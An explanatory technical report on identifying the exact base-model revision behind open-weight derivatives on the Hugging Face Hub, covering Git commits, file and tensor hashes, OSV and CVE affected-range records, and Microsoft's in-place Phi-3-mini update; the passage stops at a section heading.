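# Pinning the exact base-model revision a derivative was built from

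## Model repositories, revisions and derivatives

Developers of open-weight AI models publish the weights, which are the numbers set during training that the model uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machine, change it and publish the result. The changed model is called a derivative, and the model it was built from is the base model. Much of this sharing happens on the Hugging Face Hub, a website where developers publish models in repositories, which are folders of files with a stored history.

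Pinning a base model's revision means establishing the exact state of the base repository from which a derivative was built. The model's name is not enough to identify the files, because a developer can replace them and keep the repository's name. Two people who download the model a month apart may therefore have different weights. This matters when someone finds a flaw in the base model. If the developer publishes corrected weights in March, a version fine-tuned in February is still based on the old ones, but readers can't tell this from a page that gives only the base model's name.

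A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can repair it for every user at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, explains that open-weight developers cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update, and that downstream developers who build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A hosting site can take a model down, but copies on private disks and other sites remain. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also contrasts patching a closed model with releasing weights that spread irreversibly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that after the download, the developer has no central point from which to observe how people adapt or redistribute the model. A developer who wanted to warn the builders of every affected derivative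 would therefore have no full list of them. These arguments are based on how models are distributed, and Bengio and colleagues give no figure for how many users adopt a corrected version.

### What a repository contains

The weights take up nearly all the space in a model repository. They consist of tensors, named arrays of numbers such as a 4,096-by-4,096 table for one part of one layer. A model with seven billion weights at two bytes each needs 14 GB, which developers usually split over several files. A configuration file gives the shape of the model, such as the number of layers and the longest input it accepts. The tokenizer files define how text is split into the numbered pieces the model processes.

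Chat models also need a chat template, the file or field that turns a conversation into the text the model reads, with markers where each speaker's turn begins and ends. It is often stored in its own file, `chat_template.jinja`. FriendliAI (2025), a model-hosting company, warns publishers that chat interfaces and inference may break without it. Some repositories also contain code for model designs that the standard libraries do not support. A README file, called the model card on the Hub, documents the repository.

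A flaw can be in any of these parts except the documentation. A faulty template makes a model with good weights behave badly, and a wrong configuration value can make a model fail on long inputs while it still works on short ones. The parts also change separately. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) reproduces part of the history of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in which the developers edited the README, the tokenizer and the configuration.

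### How builders make derivatives

On the Hub, a derivative stands in one of four relations to its base, which Hugging Face labels "finetune", "adapter", "quantized" and "merge".

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data. The builder loads the base weights *W*, adjusts them in many small training steps, and saves the result, *W* + Δ, as a complete set of weight files.

An adapter leaves *W* unchanged and adds a small set of trained weights. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method, the change to a weight table is the product of two thin tables, *B* and *A*, up to a scaling factor, so the model computes with *W* + *BA*. A 4,096 by 4,096 table has about 16.8 million entries, while *B* and *A* together have 65,536 if they are 8 wide. Saving an adapter writes only the extra weights to disk, along with a configuration file. In a Hugging Face example, an adapter for facebook/opt-350m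 consists of a 6.3 MB weight file and `adapter_config.json`, which Hugging Face also requires when converting an adapter from another format. A builder can instead compute *W* + *BA* once and publish the sum as a full model, called a merged adapter.

Quantizing a model stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on smaller machines. A simple method divides each weight *w* by a scale *s*, stores the nearest whole number, and multiplies that number by *s* when the weight is needed. With *s* = 0.05, a weight of 0.237 is stored as 5 and read back as 0.25. Hugging Face suggests that publishers put quantized versions, such as GGUF files, in a separate repository and link them to the base model through a metadata field.

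Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case as a weighted average, α*W*₁ + (1 − α)*W*₂. A merge has one revision to pin for each source model. Conversions and re-uploads don't change the weight values. A conversion stores the weights in another file format, and a re-upload is a copy of the base model in someone else's repository.

All of these except the adapter come with full weights, which the builder either copied from the base or computed from the base's weights. Loading such a model does not involve the base repository, so the derivative still reflects the base as it was when the builder downloaded it and does not receive later upstream fixes. Fine-tuning may happen to weaken or remove a flaw, but this is unrelated to the developer's correction.

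A separate adapter works differently because it is useless without its base. According to Hugging Face, when a user loads an adapter with Transformers, its main model library, the loading function reads the `base_model_name_or_path` field in the adapter's configuration file, loads the base model named there, and then adds the adapter. If the field contains a repository name and nothing fixes the revision, the user gets whatever version of the base the repository offers that day. A fix to the base can therefore reach the adapter's users, even though the builder trained the adapter against the older weights.

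### How a Git-based hub names states

Models on the Hub are Git repositories, according to Hugging Face's *Repositories*. Git, the version-control system most programmers use for source code, records a folder's history as a series of snapshots. A snapshot and its metadata make up a commit. On the Hub, publishers save new or changed files in a commit, which Hugging Face's *Getting Started with Repositories* compares to a "revision" of the project. In this report, a revision is the state of a model repository at one commit.

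Each commit gets its identifier from a hash function, a calculation that turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, and changing one byte gives a different one. MIT CSAIL's *Version Control and Git*, a set of lecture notes, describes a commit as its parents (the commits directly before it), an author, a message and the snapshot of the folder. Git applies the hash function SHA-1 to all this to produce the commit hash, which is 40 hexadecimal characters long. Any change to a commit would change its hash, so an "edit" to the history creates a new commit with a new hash.

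When someone copies every file of a base model into a new repository, the copy gets a different commit hash because its commit has a different author line, a different message and no earlier commits as parents. A search for the original's commit hash will therefore miss the copy, even if the weight files are byte-for-byte identical.

A 40-character commit hash is hard to remember, so Git also has references, which are readable names that point to commits. A branch is a reference that moves forward with each new commit, and the default branch on the Hub is `main`. A tag, such as `v1.0`, is a reference that a developer attaches to a particular commit to mark a release. By convention a tag stays where it is, but MIT CSAIL classes all references as changeable, and an owner can delete a tag and create it again on another commit. Tags are also scarce. The data of Castaño and colleagues cover more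 than 200,000 commits in over 50,000 models but only about 1,200 releases, so for most states of most models the commit hash is the only exact name.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes that a scientist with open weights and enough computing power can run a known version of a model, which is fixed by definition. Open weights do not guarantee this stability, because the developer may update the model or it may become unavailable. The scientist must have kept the files or recorded the commit. A recorded commit is useful only if it still exists, and repository owners can delete or rewrite the history.

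Git handles very large files poorly. Cloning a repository downloads every old version of every file, which for model weights could mean many gigabytes of unneeded data. The Hub therefore keeps large files in remote storage and leaves a small pointer file in the Git repository, as Hugging Face describes in *Xet*, the introduction to its current storage system. The older system, Git LFS (Large File Storage), also used pointer files. An LFS pointer is a few lines of text. *Model & Dataset Downloading*, the manual of the non-Hugging Face toolkit OmniGenBench, shows one with a version line, a line that begins `oid sha256:` and a size in bytes. The string after `sha256:` is the large file's SHA-256 hash, which is 64 hexadecimal characters long and comes from a stronger hash function than SHA-1. According to Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview*, the newer pointers contain the same information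 plus one field for the new storage.

If a developer replaces a weight file, its SHA-256 hash changes, which in turn changes the text of the pointer file, the snapshot that contains the pointer, and the commit hash. A commit hash therefore fixes the weights too, even though Git never stores them. The pointers also make it easier to compare weights across a long history, because a few lines of text stand in for a file of several gigabytes. OmniGenBench treats them as a hazard, because a user who clones without the LFS extension gets pointers instead of weights and the model fails to load.

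### From "main" to files on disk

If a script requests a model without specifying a revision, the download function takes the latest version from the `main` branch. A `revision` argument overrides this default and accepts a branch, a tag, a pull request (a proposed change the owner has not yet accepted) or a commit hash. Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* lists these options and states that a commit hash must be given in full, not as the common seven-character abbreviation.

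The name `main` has to become a commit before the library can file anything away. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*, a specification of the folder where downloads go, shows the outcome on disk:

1. In the folder `refs/`, the library writes a file named `main`. Its single line is the full commit hash to which the branch pointed at the time of the download.
2. In `blobs/`, it stores the contents of each file under a hash. Small files that Git tracks directly go by their SHA-1 hash, and large ones by their SHA-256 hash.
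3. In `snapshots/`, it creates a folder named after the commit hash. Inside are the ordinary file names, each a link to the matching contents in `blobs/`.

When the same file is requested again, the program treats a revision name of 40 hexadecimal characters as a commit hash. For any other name, it reads the hash from `refs/`. It then looks in the snapshot folder for that commit. The download function returns a path that includes this folder, so a training script that logs its file paths also logs the commit hash, even if its author didn't intend it to.

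Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* gives an example in which the developer publishes a new commit and `main` moves from `aaaaaa` to `bbbbbb`. At the next download from `main`, the library overwrites the line in `refs/main` with `bbbbbb` and creates a second snapshot folder. The folder for `aaaaaa` stays until the user deletes it, so a builder's computer may still have the exact files a derivative was built from, years after the base model changed. But when there are two snapshot folders, the cache does not show which one a given training run used, and `refs/main` reflects only the most recent download.

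Some builders download models into a folder they choose, outside the cache. The library stores metadata about the files in a hidden subfolder there, and Hugging Face tells users they can safely remove that subfolder afterwards. The model still runs without it, but anyone tracing the model then has only the file contents in that folder as evidence.

A branch could also move during a download. In *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, a Hugging Face forum thread, a user asks whether Transformers keeps to one commit while it fetches a model's files. According to the reply, some single-file downloads still use the requested name, in which case a builder could end up with files from two commits. This is one reply's interpretation of the source code and needs checking. Requesting the full commit hash avoids the problem.

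### Weight revisions

A commit hash is more specific than many purposes require. It covers the whole folder, so correcting a typo in the README produces a new hash even though the weights stay the same. Hugging Face's cache specification gives an example with two commits of a small model, EsperBERTo-small, whose hashes begin with `2439f6` and `bbc77c`. The README differs between them, but the 321 MB weight file is the same, so the cache stores it once, and fine-tuning from either commit starts from the same weights.

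All commits in a repository that hold identical weight files count as one weight revision. An invented repository shows how counting weight revisions differs from counting commits. It has six commits (C1 to C6), two sets of weight files (W1 and W2) and two chat templates (T1 and T2).

| Commit | Component that changed | Weights | Chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | All of them (first upload) | W1 | T1 |
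| C2 | README: a corrected licence note | W1 | T1 |
| C3 | Chat template: a missing end-of-turn marker added | W1 | T2 |
| C4 | Weights: new files after further training | W2 | T2 |
| C5 | README: a paragraph on the new weights | W2 | T2 |
| C6 | Configuration: a longer maximum input | W2 | T2 |

The repository has six commit hashes and two weight revisions. C1, C2 and C3 contain the first revision, W1, and C4, C5 and C6 contain the second. Suppose W1 has a flaw that the further training removed. An investigator who wants to know whether a fine-tuned model started from the flawed weights can rely on evidence that the builder downloaded the base before C4, without identifying the exact commit or whether the download came before or after the licence note.

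The same grouping is too coarse for a flaw in the chat template. The missing marker affects C1 and C2 but not C3, although all three have the weights W1, so proof that a derivative started from W1 does not show which template it uses. The builder may also have written a new template, in which case neither T1 nor T2 is relevant. An affected range, the set of revisions that contain a flaw, therefore has to be based on the component that contains the flaw.

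The commits that share a weight revision need not be consecutive, either. If the developer found W2 disappointing and restored the old files in a seventh commit, that commit would belong with C1, C2 and C3. A download made after C4 could then still contain the flawed weights, so the order of the commits alone would be misleading.

### File hashes and tensor hashes

Developers convert weight files to other formats for speed, safety or compatibility, which can change a file's hash without changing any of its weights. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models and their upstream* (2025), a study of changes to model repositories on the Hub and on GitHub, lists conversion between PyTorch's own format, ONNX and Safetensors among its recurring topics.

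Files that hold identical weights can have different SHA-256 hashes, because the hash in a pointer file covers the whole file, including its packaging. For example, a tensor containing 1.0 and −2.0 in the usual 32-bit format occupies eight bytes, `00 00 80 3F` and `00 00 00 C0`. A Safetensors file stores the length of its header, then the header, which lists each tensor's name, number type and shape, and then the eight bytes. A current PyTorch file is a zip archive that stores an index in Python's storage format and the same eight bytes in a separate entry. A program that loads either file gets 1.0 and −2.0, but the files have different hashes. Splitting the weights over six files instead of three also changes the hashes, as does adding a line of metadata to a Safetensors header.

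Hashing each tensor separately removes the effect of file packaging from the comparison. A program loads the weights, takes each tensor by name, writes out its number type, shape and values in a fixed byte order, and hashes the result. If the developer of the invented repository replaced the PyTorch files of C6 with Safetensors files, the file hashes would indicate a third weight revision, W3. The tensor hashes of W2 and W3 would all match, so any flaw in the values of W2 would also be in W3. Computing tensor hashes requires downloading all the weights, whereas the file hash can be read from the pointer.

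Converting a model's weights to a different precision changes its tensor hashes. Many builders store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only the first half of the 32-bit pattern, after rounding. The number 1.0 keeps its exact value, but it is now stored as the two bytes `80 3F` instead of four, so a hash of the raw bytes changes. Rounding also changes some values, such as 0.1, which is about 0.1000000015 in the 32-bit format and 0.10009765625 in bfloat16. An investigator who suspects such a conversion can round the base model's tensors in the same way before hashing them. Some conversions also rename tensors or join several into one, and the investigator has to undo those changes before comparing hashes.

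## Writing an affected range for a model

Publishers of software security advisories state which versions of a program have a flaw, and users check whether theirs is one of them. Most publishers give a range that starts at the version that introduced the flaw and ends just before the version that fixed it. The same notation can describe a flaw in a model, with commit hashes in place of version numbers.

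Two formats are common. One is the CVE format, used in the CVE Program's public catalogue, which gives each listed flaw an identifier such as CVE-2026-4372. The other is the Open Source Vulnerability (OSV) format, which is for databases of flaws in open-source packages. According to *Getting to know the Open Source Vulnerability (OSV) format*, an overview by the open-source security industry group OpenSSF, OSV's way of writing ranges directly informed version 5 of the CVE format, so the two have much in common.

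### Version ranges in CVE and OSV records

A CVE record lists affected products, each with a list of version entries. In one example from CVE's guide to the format, `version` is 2.0.0, `lessThan` is 2.5.2, `versionType` is `semver` and `status` is `affected`. A version *V* matches this entry if 2.0.0 ≤ *V* < 2.5.2, so 2.5.1 is affected and 2.5.2, which contains the fix, is not.

Every range needs a `versionType` because numbering systems order versions differently. Semantic versioning (`semver`) puts `1.0.0-cr1` before `1.0.0-m1`, while Maven, a Java package system, puts it after. A publisher can also enter `custom`, but then a program has no rule for comparing versions and cannot evaluate the range. A version that matches no entry takes the product's `defaultStatus`, which is `unknown` unless the publisher sets it to `affected` or `unaffected`.

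*Open Source Vulnerability format* (Chang and Cox, 2026) instead defines a range as a list of events. Each of the four kinds of event has a rough equivalent in CVE.

| OSV event | Meaning | Nearest CVE equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| `introduced` | First version with the flaw (`0` means a point before every version) | `version` |
| `fixed` | First version without the flaw | `lessThan`; in a Git range, a `changes` entry with the status `unaffected` |
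| `last_affected` | Last version known to have the flaw | `lessThanOrEqual` |
| `limit` | Restricts a Git range to the commits that lead up to this one | `lessThan` in a Git range |

A range can contain `fixed` or `last_affected` events but not both, and Chang and Cox strongly recommend `fixed`. With `last_affected`, a program treats every later version as unaffected, even though the publisher may only be assuming that the next release will fix the problem.

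### Testing whether a commit is in a Git range

Git history can branch, so commits don't always form a single line as version numbers do. Both formats therefore define "less than" by ancestry, not date. Commit *u* is less than commit *v* if *u* is an ancestor of *v*, meaning that *v* was built on *u*, directly or through other commits. If two commits are on separate branches, neither is less than the other.

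To test a commit *v* against an OSV range, a program proceeds as follows:

1. It obtains a copy of the repository's history, because a hash on its own contains no information about order.
2. If the range has `limit` events, it checks that *v* is an ancestor of at least one of them. If not, *v* is outside the range.
3. It sorts the other events so that ancestors come before descendants, and sets the status of *v* to "not vulnerable".
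4. It goes through the events in order. At an `introduced` event, the status becomes "vulnerable" if *v* is that commit or a descendant of it. At a `fixed` event, the status becomes "not vulnerable" under the same condition. At a `last_affected` event, it becomes "not vulnerable" only if *v* is a descendant.
5. The status after the last event is the result.

Suppose a repository has a main line of four commits and a side branch of two, and that commit B introduced a flaw that commit D fixed.

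```
A---B---C---D      main
     \
      E---F        side branch
```

Commit A is not vulnerable, because it does not descend from B. C is vulnerable, because it descends from B but not from D, which contains the fix. D itself is not vulnerable. E and F are vulnerable too, since they descend from B and their branch lacks the fix. If the developer copies the fix to the side branch in a new commit, G, it has its own hash and does not descend from D. The test would therefore report G as vulnerable until the publisher adds it to the record as a second `fixed` event, which Chang and Cox require for this reason.

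Writing D as a `limit` event instead of a `fixed` event restricts the range to ancestors of D, so the program reports B and C as vulnerable but wrongly clears E and F. In a CVE record, `lessThan` has the same effect when the versions are Git commits. CVE's guide avoids the problem with a range from `0` to `*`, which covers the whole repository, and a `changes` list that gives the status from each introducing or fixing commit onward.

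### CVE-2026-4372, a flaw in the loading code

A flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library provides an example of such a range. According to CVE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), an attacker could publish a model whose `config.json` named a second repository in an internal field. When a victim loaded the model with the standard `from_pretrained()` call, the library downloaded Python code from that repository and ran it with the victim's full rights. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* adds that the attack worked even when the user had set `trust_remote_code=False`, the recommended protection.

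This flaw is in the loading code, not in any model, so the base model's revision doesn't affect it. Upgrading the library to version 5.3.0 removes the flaw for every model.

Reports of the flaw give the affected versions as 4.56.0 up to, but not including, 5.3.0. Citing the technical disclosure, VPN Central's *Hugging Face Transformers RCE Flaw Can Run Code Through Malicious Model Configs* dates the flaw's introduction to late August 2025 and its fix to March 2026, which fits that range. The CVE record is much broader, with a `version` of "unspecified", a `lessThan` of 5.3.0 and a `versionType` of `custom`. Programs that follow CVE's guide cannot evaluate this range, and people will read it as every release before 5.3.0, including years of releases that predate the bug.

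OSV converted the record into a Git range that runs from `0` to the fix commit. In the version of 5 August 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) also lists affected version names, going back to v0.1.2 but leaving out 4.56.0, the 4.57 releases and 5.0 to 5.2, which are the main releases reported to have the flaw. A program that only looks up version names in this list would therefore miss 4.56.0, while one that tests commits against the Git range would still find it vulnerable, because that release came before the fix and cannot descend from it.

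### How often software ranges are wrong

Researchers have found many such errors, mostly in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government database that adds details to CVE entries. An early study, *The (Un)Reliability of NVD Vulnerable Versions Data* (2013), examined 539 entries for Google's Chrome browser. The researchers could verify 167 of them, and 134 of those (80%) had wrong versions, some too old and some too new. *Cleaning the NVD* (2020) cites an error rate of roughly 25% for Chrome, which matches 134 out of all 539 entries and so counts every unverifiable entry as correct.

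Some ranges are too narrow because the publisher recorded only the version in which someone found the flaw. *VERCATION* (2024) describes a flaw in the image library OpenJPEG for which the NVD listed only version 2.2.0, although the true range was wider. Other ranges are too wide. In *Incorrect affected range in OSV record for CVE-2024-24267*, Zhang (2025) told OSV that its range for the media tool GPAC included early versions that never contained the vulnerable code. An OSV maintainer replied that the version data came from the NVD, on a best-effort basis, so agreement between the two databases is weak evidence that a range is right.

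Errors in affected ranges can also enter scanner benchmarks. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (2026) built its reference data by querying OSV for the flaws that apply to each package version. A scanner would lose points for a correct result that contradicted a faulty OSV range.

In *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) established the affected ranges by hand for 1,128 vulnerabilities from nine C and C++ projects, including the Linux kernel and OpenSSL. Two annotators independently identified the faulty code for each vulnerability and traced it to the commit that introduced it, and a third settled disagreements. The first two disagreed on 134 vulnerabilities (11.9%), although each annotator had eight years of experience.

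Chen and colleagues then ran 12 automatic tools on the same vulnerabilities. Six of these trace the history backwards from the fix, and six search old versions for code that resembles the faulty code. A result counted as accurate only if it contained exactly the affected versions. The best single tool, VCCFinder, was accurate for 44.9% of the vulnerabilities, and combinations of tools stayed below 60%. VCCFinder found all the affected versions in 68.8% of cases, sometimes with unaffected ones included. Some of its errors would therefore only cause needless warnings, but it still missed affected versions for nearly a third of the vulnerabilities.

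Newer tools have better results on narrower tests. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits*, report F1 scores above 94% for their own tool on two projects, tcpdump and Vim. F1 includes credit for partly correct ranges, so these scores are not comparable with the 45%. They also reported 16 wrong version records to the NVD, which confirmed and corrected all of them. These cases show that errors persist, but they don't measure how often errors occur.

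All these studies concern source code, where an expert can read the lines that caused the flaw. Nobody can read a weight file this way, so the publisher of a model advisory has to find the limits of the affected range by testing. There is less to test, though, because a repository with six commits may have only two weight revisions.

### A record for flawed weights

An advisory for a model first needs an unambiguous name for it. The package URL is a standard notation for naming software packages, which Ecma International, a standards body, published as *ECMA-427* (2025). According to Ecma International's *Package-URL specification*, it has seven components:

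`scheme:type/namespace/name@version?qualifiers#subpath`

The scheme is always `pkg`. The type is a short name for the package system, and Package URL's *PURL TYPES* lists the known ones, such as `npm` and `pypi`. Models on the Hugging Face Hub have the type `huggingface`, with the repository owner as the namespace and a commit hash as the version. Suppose the invented repository with commits C1 to C6 belongs to a developer called example-lab, and the model is called harbor-7b. The package URL of one of its revisions might be:

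`pkg:huggingface/example-lab/harbor-7b@3f9c1e7ab2d04586c7e19f0a4d83b5621e7fc094`

A builder could put this line in a derivative's documentation or bill of materials (a list of a product's parts) to record the exact base.

Suppose the first weights, W1 (C1 to C3), give dangerous advice about drug doses, and the further training that produced W2 (C4 to C6) corrected this. The affected part of an OSV record could then look as follows, with C1 and the other labels standing for full 40-character hashes:

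```json
"affected": [{
  "ranges": [{
    "type": "GIT",
    "repo": "clone address of example-lab/harbor-7b",
    "events": [
      {"introduced": "C1"},
      {"fixed": "C4"}
    ]
  }],
  "versions": ["C1", "C2", "C3"],
  "database_specific": {
    "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-lab/harbor-7b",
    "component": "weights",
    "weight_file_sha256": ["hash of each W1 file"]
  }
}]
```

C2 descends from C1 but not from C4, so a derivative built from C2 has a base in the affected range. C5 descends from both, so the base of a derivative built from it is out of range. If the developer later restored the old weights in a seventh commit, the publisher would add a second `introduced` event at C7.

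OSV requires the `versions` list alongside a Git range because nobody can evaluate the range without a copy of the repository. For a model, the list is usually short, and it stays useful even if the owner deletes or rewrites the history.

The package URL is under `database_specific`, a field for a database's own additions, because OSV's regular `package` field requires an ecosystem from a fixed list, which includes no model hub in version 1.7.5 of the format (January 2026). OSV's record for the Transformers flaw likewise identifies the software by its Git repository. A CVE record has a more natural place for the package URL, since CVE Project's *CVE Record Format version 5.2.0* added a `packageURL` field for affected products. In that record, the publisher would set `versionType` to `git`, give the whole repository the status `unaffected`, and list a change to `affected` at C1 and another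 back to `unaffected` at C4.

This record is invented because, as of October 2026, a search had found no CVE, OSV or other advisory that limits a flaw to particular revisions of a model's weights. The search was not exhaustive, so one may exist. The closest match was CVE-2026-4372, whose affected range consists of library versions.

### Advisories that give only the model's name

Suppose example-lab had published only a notice that "harbor-7b gives dangerous advice about drug doses", and later marked the model as fixed. A user who checks derivatives by the name of their base would get these results:

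| Derivative | Weights it started from | While the notice is open | After the developer marks the model as fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from C2 | W1 (flawed) | Flagged | Wrongly cleared |
| Quantized from C5 | W2 (corrected) | Wrongly flagged | Cleared |
| Fine-tuned from someone's re-upload of C3 | W1 (flawed) | Missed | Missed |

A notice that identifies the affected model only by name causes false alarms for derivatives of the corrected weights. Closing the notice then wrongly suggests that derivatives of the old weights are safe. The second error is worse because those flawed derivatives stay in use and their builders have no reason to check them again.

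A range of commit hashes corrects the first two rows but not the third, because the re-upload has its own commit hashes and its page may not mention example-lab. The SHA-256 hashes of the W1 files would identify the re-upload, but OSV's test does not use them, so someone would have to write a tool that does.

### Where models differ from software

A developer may publish the corrected model in a new repository, say harbor-7b-v2. Its first commit has no ancestor in the old repository, so the Git test cannot place it before or after any revision there. The record for the old repository would have an `introduced` event and no `fixed` event, which correctly marks every revision in it as affected. In this case, the full repository name is enough to tell whether a derivative's base has the flaw. The publisher still has to name the replacement in the advisory text, because the range does not link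 the two repositories.

Fixes are also harder to pass on for models than for software. When a software patch changes only a few lines, the maintainer of a modified copy can often make the same change. Fixing a model through further training can change every weight. The builder of a fine-tuned model *W*₁ + Δ could add the difference between the new and old weights to get *W*₂ + Δ, but Δ was trained to work with *W*₁, and neither the developer nor the builder has tested it with *W*₂. The dependable way to adopt the fix is to repeat the fine-tuning on *W*₂, which requires the original training data and the money for another run.

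Each flaw also needs its own range that names the affected component, because example-lab fixed harbor-7b's chat template at C3 but its weights only at C4. A CVE record can list the affected source files in an optional field, and a package URL can point to a single file with a subpath such as `#chat_template.jinja`.

Even "the weights" can be ambiguous. In a GitHub issue, a user of the package-URL specification explains that one Hugging Face repository can contain the same model in several formats, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, and that the package URL does not distinguish between them. The user proposes adding a qualifier such as `distro=pytorch`. If a developer corrects the PyTorch file but not the TensorFlow one, the same commit contains both corrected and flawed weights, and a derivative built from that commit is affected only if its builder loaded the TensorFlow file.

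Harmful behaviour in a model is usually a matter of degree, unlike a missing bounds check in a program, so whether a revision counts as fixed depends on a threshold. Suppose W1 gives a dangerous dose in answer to 24 of 200 test questions (12%) and W2 to 6 (3%). With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval for W2's true rate runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%, so a publisher who set the threshold at 5% could not be sure that W2 meets it. An advisory for this kind of flaw therefore needs to include the test questions, the settings and the threshold. For revisions near the threshold, CVE's status `unknown` is more accurate than `affected` or `unaffected`.

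The revision that introduced the flaw can also be unknown. For source code, tools such as *MAS-SZZ* (2026) use the fix to find the faulty statements, then trace them back through the repository to the commit that first added them. Weight files have no statements to trace. The publisher can start the range at `0`, as OSV did for Transformers, but this wrongly marks any sound revisions before the flaw as affected. Testing the first weight revision takes little effort. If it already has the flaw, the range correctly starts at the first commit, and the flaw came from training before the upload or from an earlier model the developer started with.

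### A base in range and an affected derivative

A derivative built from a base revision in the affected range may not have the flaw itself, because fine-tuning, quantization or merging may have removed it. Showing that the flaw survived requires evidence of the derivative's behaviour, separate from the evidence of its origin.

The same gap exists in software, where a program can include a flawed library without using the flawed part. *A Comparative Study of Vulnerability Reporting by Software Composition Analysis Tools* (2021) examined 2,489 alerts from the scanner Steady, which can also analyse whether a program uses the vulnerable code. In 84.2% of the alerts the program did not use the package at all, and in another 13.7% it used only other parts. The program could reach the vulnerable code in 54 cases (2.1%). When the researchers observed programs as they ran, the programs executed vulnerable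 code in 41 cases.

These percentages do not carry over to models. A program can go years without calling a library function, but a fine-tuned language model normally uses the weights it inherited from its base every time it produces text. A flaw in those weights is therefore more likely to remain in a derivative than the 2.1% suggests, though how much more likely depends on the flaw and on what the builder did to the model.

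For an exact re-upload, the second claim follows from the first as long as the user runs it with the same template and settings. Quantizing changes each value slightly but often leaves the behaviour in place. Fine-tuning harbor-7b on carefully checked medical answers may have removed the dosing flaw without the builder knowing it existed, while fine-tuning the corrected W2 on poor data may have brought it back. For both quantized and fine-tuned models, the way to find out is to run the advisory's test questions on the derivative itself.

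If the derivative still has the flaw, its publisher can issue a separate advisory. Chang and Cox provide an `upstream` field for the identifier of the base model's advisory. They reserve the `aliases` field for records of the same flaw in the same software, where one patch fixes both. That field does not fit a derivative, because correcting harbor-7b does not repair a model fine-tuned from the old weights. The upstream relation is also transitive, so an advisory for a quantized copy of the fine-tuned model would lead back through the fine-tune's advisory to the one for harbor-7b.

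## How open-weight models change under an unchanged name

The publisher of an advisory must find the commits that changed the relevant files before writing an affected range. Some developers do an in-place re-release, putting new weights or other working files in the existing repository under the same model name. Others publish a successor under a new name. Owners can also rename or delete a repository, or rewrite its history. Each of these changes has a different effect on tracing derivatives.

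| Change | Derivatives it separates | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New weights in the same repository | Those built from the old weights and those built from the new ones | New SHA-256 hashes in the pointer files |
| Corrected configuration, tokenizer or chat template | Those whose builders used the old file and those whose builders used the new one | An edit to a text file that anyone can read |
| Successor in a new repository | Those that name the old model and those that name the new one | Two repository names |
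| Repository renamed | None, because the files stay the same | The old name in derivatives' documentation |
| Repository deleted | None | Re-uploads and copies on users' disks |
| Deleted name registered by someone else | Those built from the first owner's files and those built from the second owner's | A new history, unconnected to the old one |
| History rewritten | None, if the current files stay the same | Recorded commit hashes that the repository no longer contains |

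### New weights for Phi-3-mini

Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct is a small Microsoft chat model with 3.8 billion weights. In June 2024, Microsoft trained it on additional examples and put the new weights in the same repository, `microsoft/Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct`. The model card on Hugging Face describes this as "an update over the original instruction-tuned Phi-3-mini release" based on customer feedback. According to the card, the new version is better at following instructions, reasoning and holding longer conversations. It also explicitly supports system messages, which are instructions placed before the user's first turn.

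The card compares the two versions on seven tests, listed here from the largest gain to the smallest:

| Test | Original | June 2024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON structure output | 11.5 | 52.3 | 40.8 |
| XML structure output | 14.4 | 49.8 | 35.4 |
| Instructions Challenge | 24.6 | 42.3 | 17.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 23.7 | 30.6 | 6.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 68.8 | 70.9 | 2.1 |
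| Instruction Extra Hard | 5.7 | 6.0 | 0.3 |
| Instruction Hard | 4.9 | 5.1 | 0.2 |

Microsoft made these measurements itself, some of them on internal test sets. The score for JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data, rose by 40.8 points, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose by only 2.1. A user who compared the two versions on MMLU might have attributed the difference to test settings, but one whose program reads the model's JSON output would have noticed a very different model under the same name.

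The example code on the card loads the model by name without specifying a revision. A builder who ran the same fine-tuning script before and after the update would have started from different weights, but both derivatives would be listed under the same base model name. An adapter trained on the original weights now loads onto the June weights unless its configuration or the user's code pins the revision. Replacing the weights in the main repository does not change the GGUF and ONNX versions, which Microsoft publishes in separate repositories.

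The re-release can also mislead people who compare a derivative with its base. The card's main benchmark table, which compares Phi-3-mini with other companies' models, has scores only for the new weights. If a builder fine-tuned the original weights and the result scored 30 on the JSON test, it would be 22 points below the current base, so the fine-tuning would seem to have lowered the score. It would actually have raised the score by more than 18 points, from the original 11.5.

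Microsoft documented the change well. The model card gives the previous version's full commit hash, `ff07dc01615f8113924aed013115ab2abd32115b`, which anyone can pass as the `revision` argument to download the original weights, as long as the commit remains in the repository.

The hash alone is not enough to define an affected range, however. If someone found a flaw that only the original weights have, the `fixed` event would need the first commit with the new weights, which the card does not identify. The publisher could enter `ff07dc0` as `last_affected` instead, but this would wrongly mark as unaffected any later commit that still contained the old weights, such as one that only edited the README. Comparing the weight files' hashes from `ff07dc0` onward would show which commit changed the weights.

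The update is a sensible place to test for a change in behaviour, but it is not evidence that any given flaw disappeared, because the card does not call it a fix or identify a particular flaw in the original weights. More training can also introduce new flaws. Microsoft expected most users to benefit from the update but still encouraged them to test it in their own applications.

### Corrections to tokenizers and chat templates

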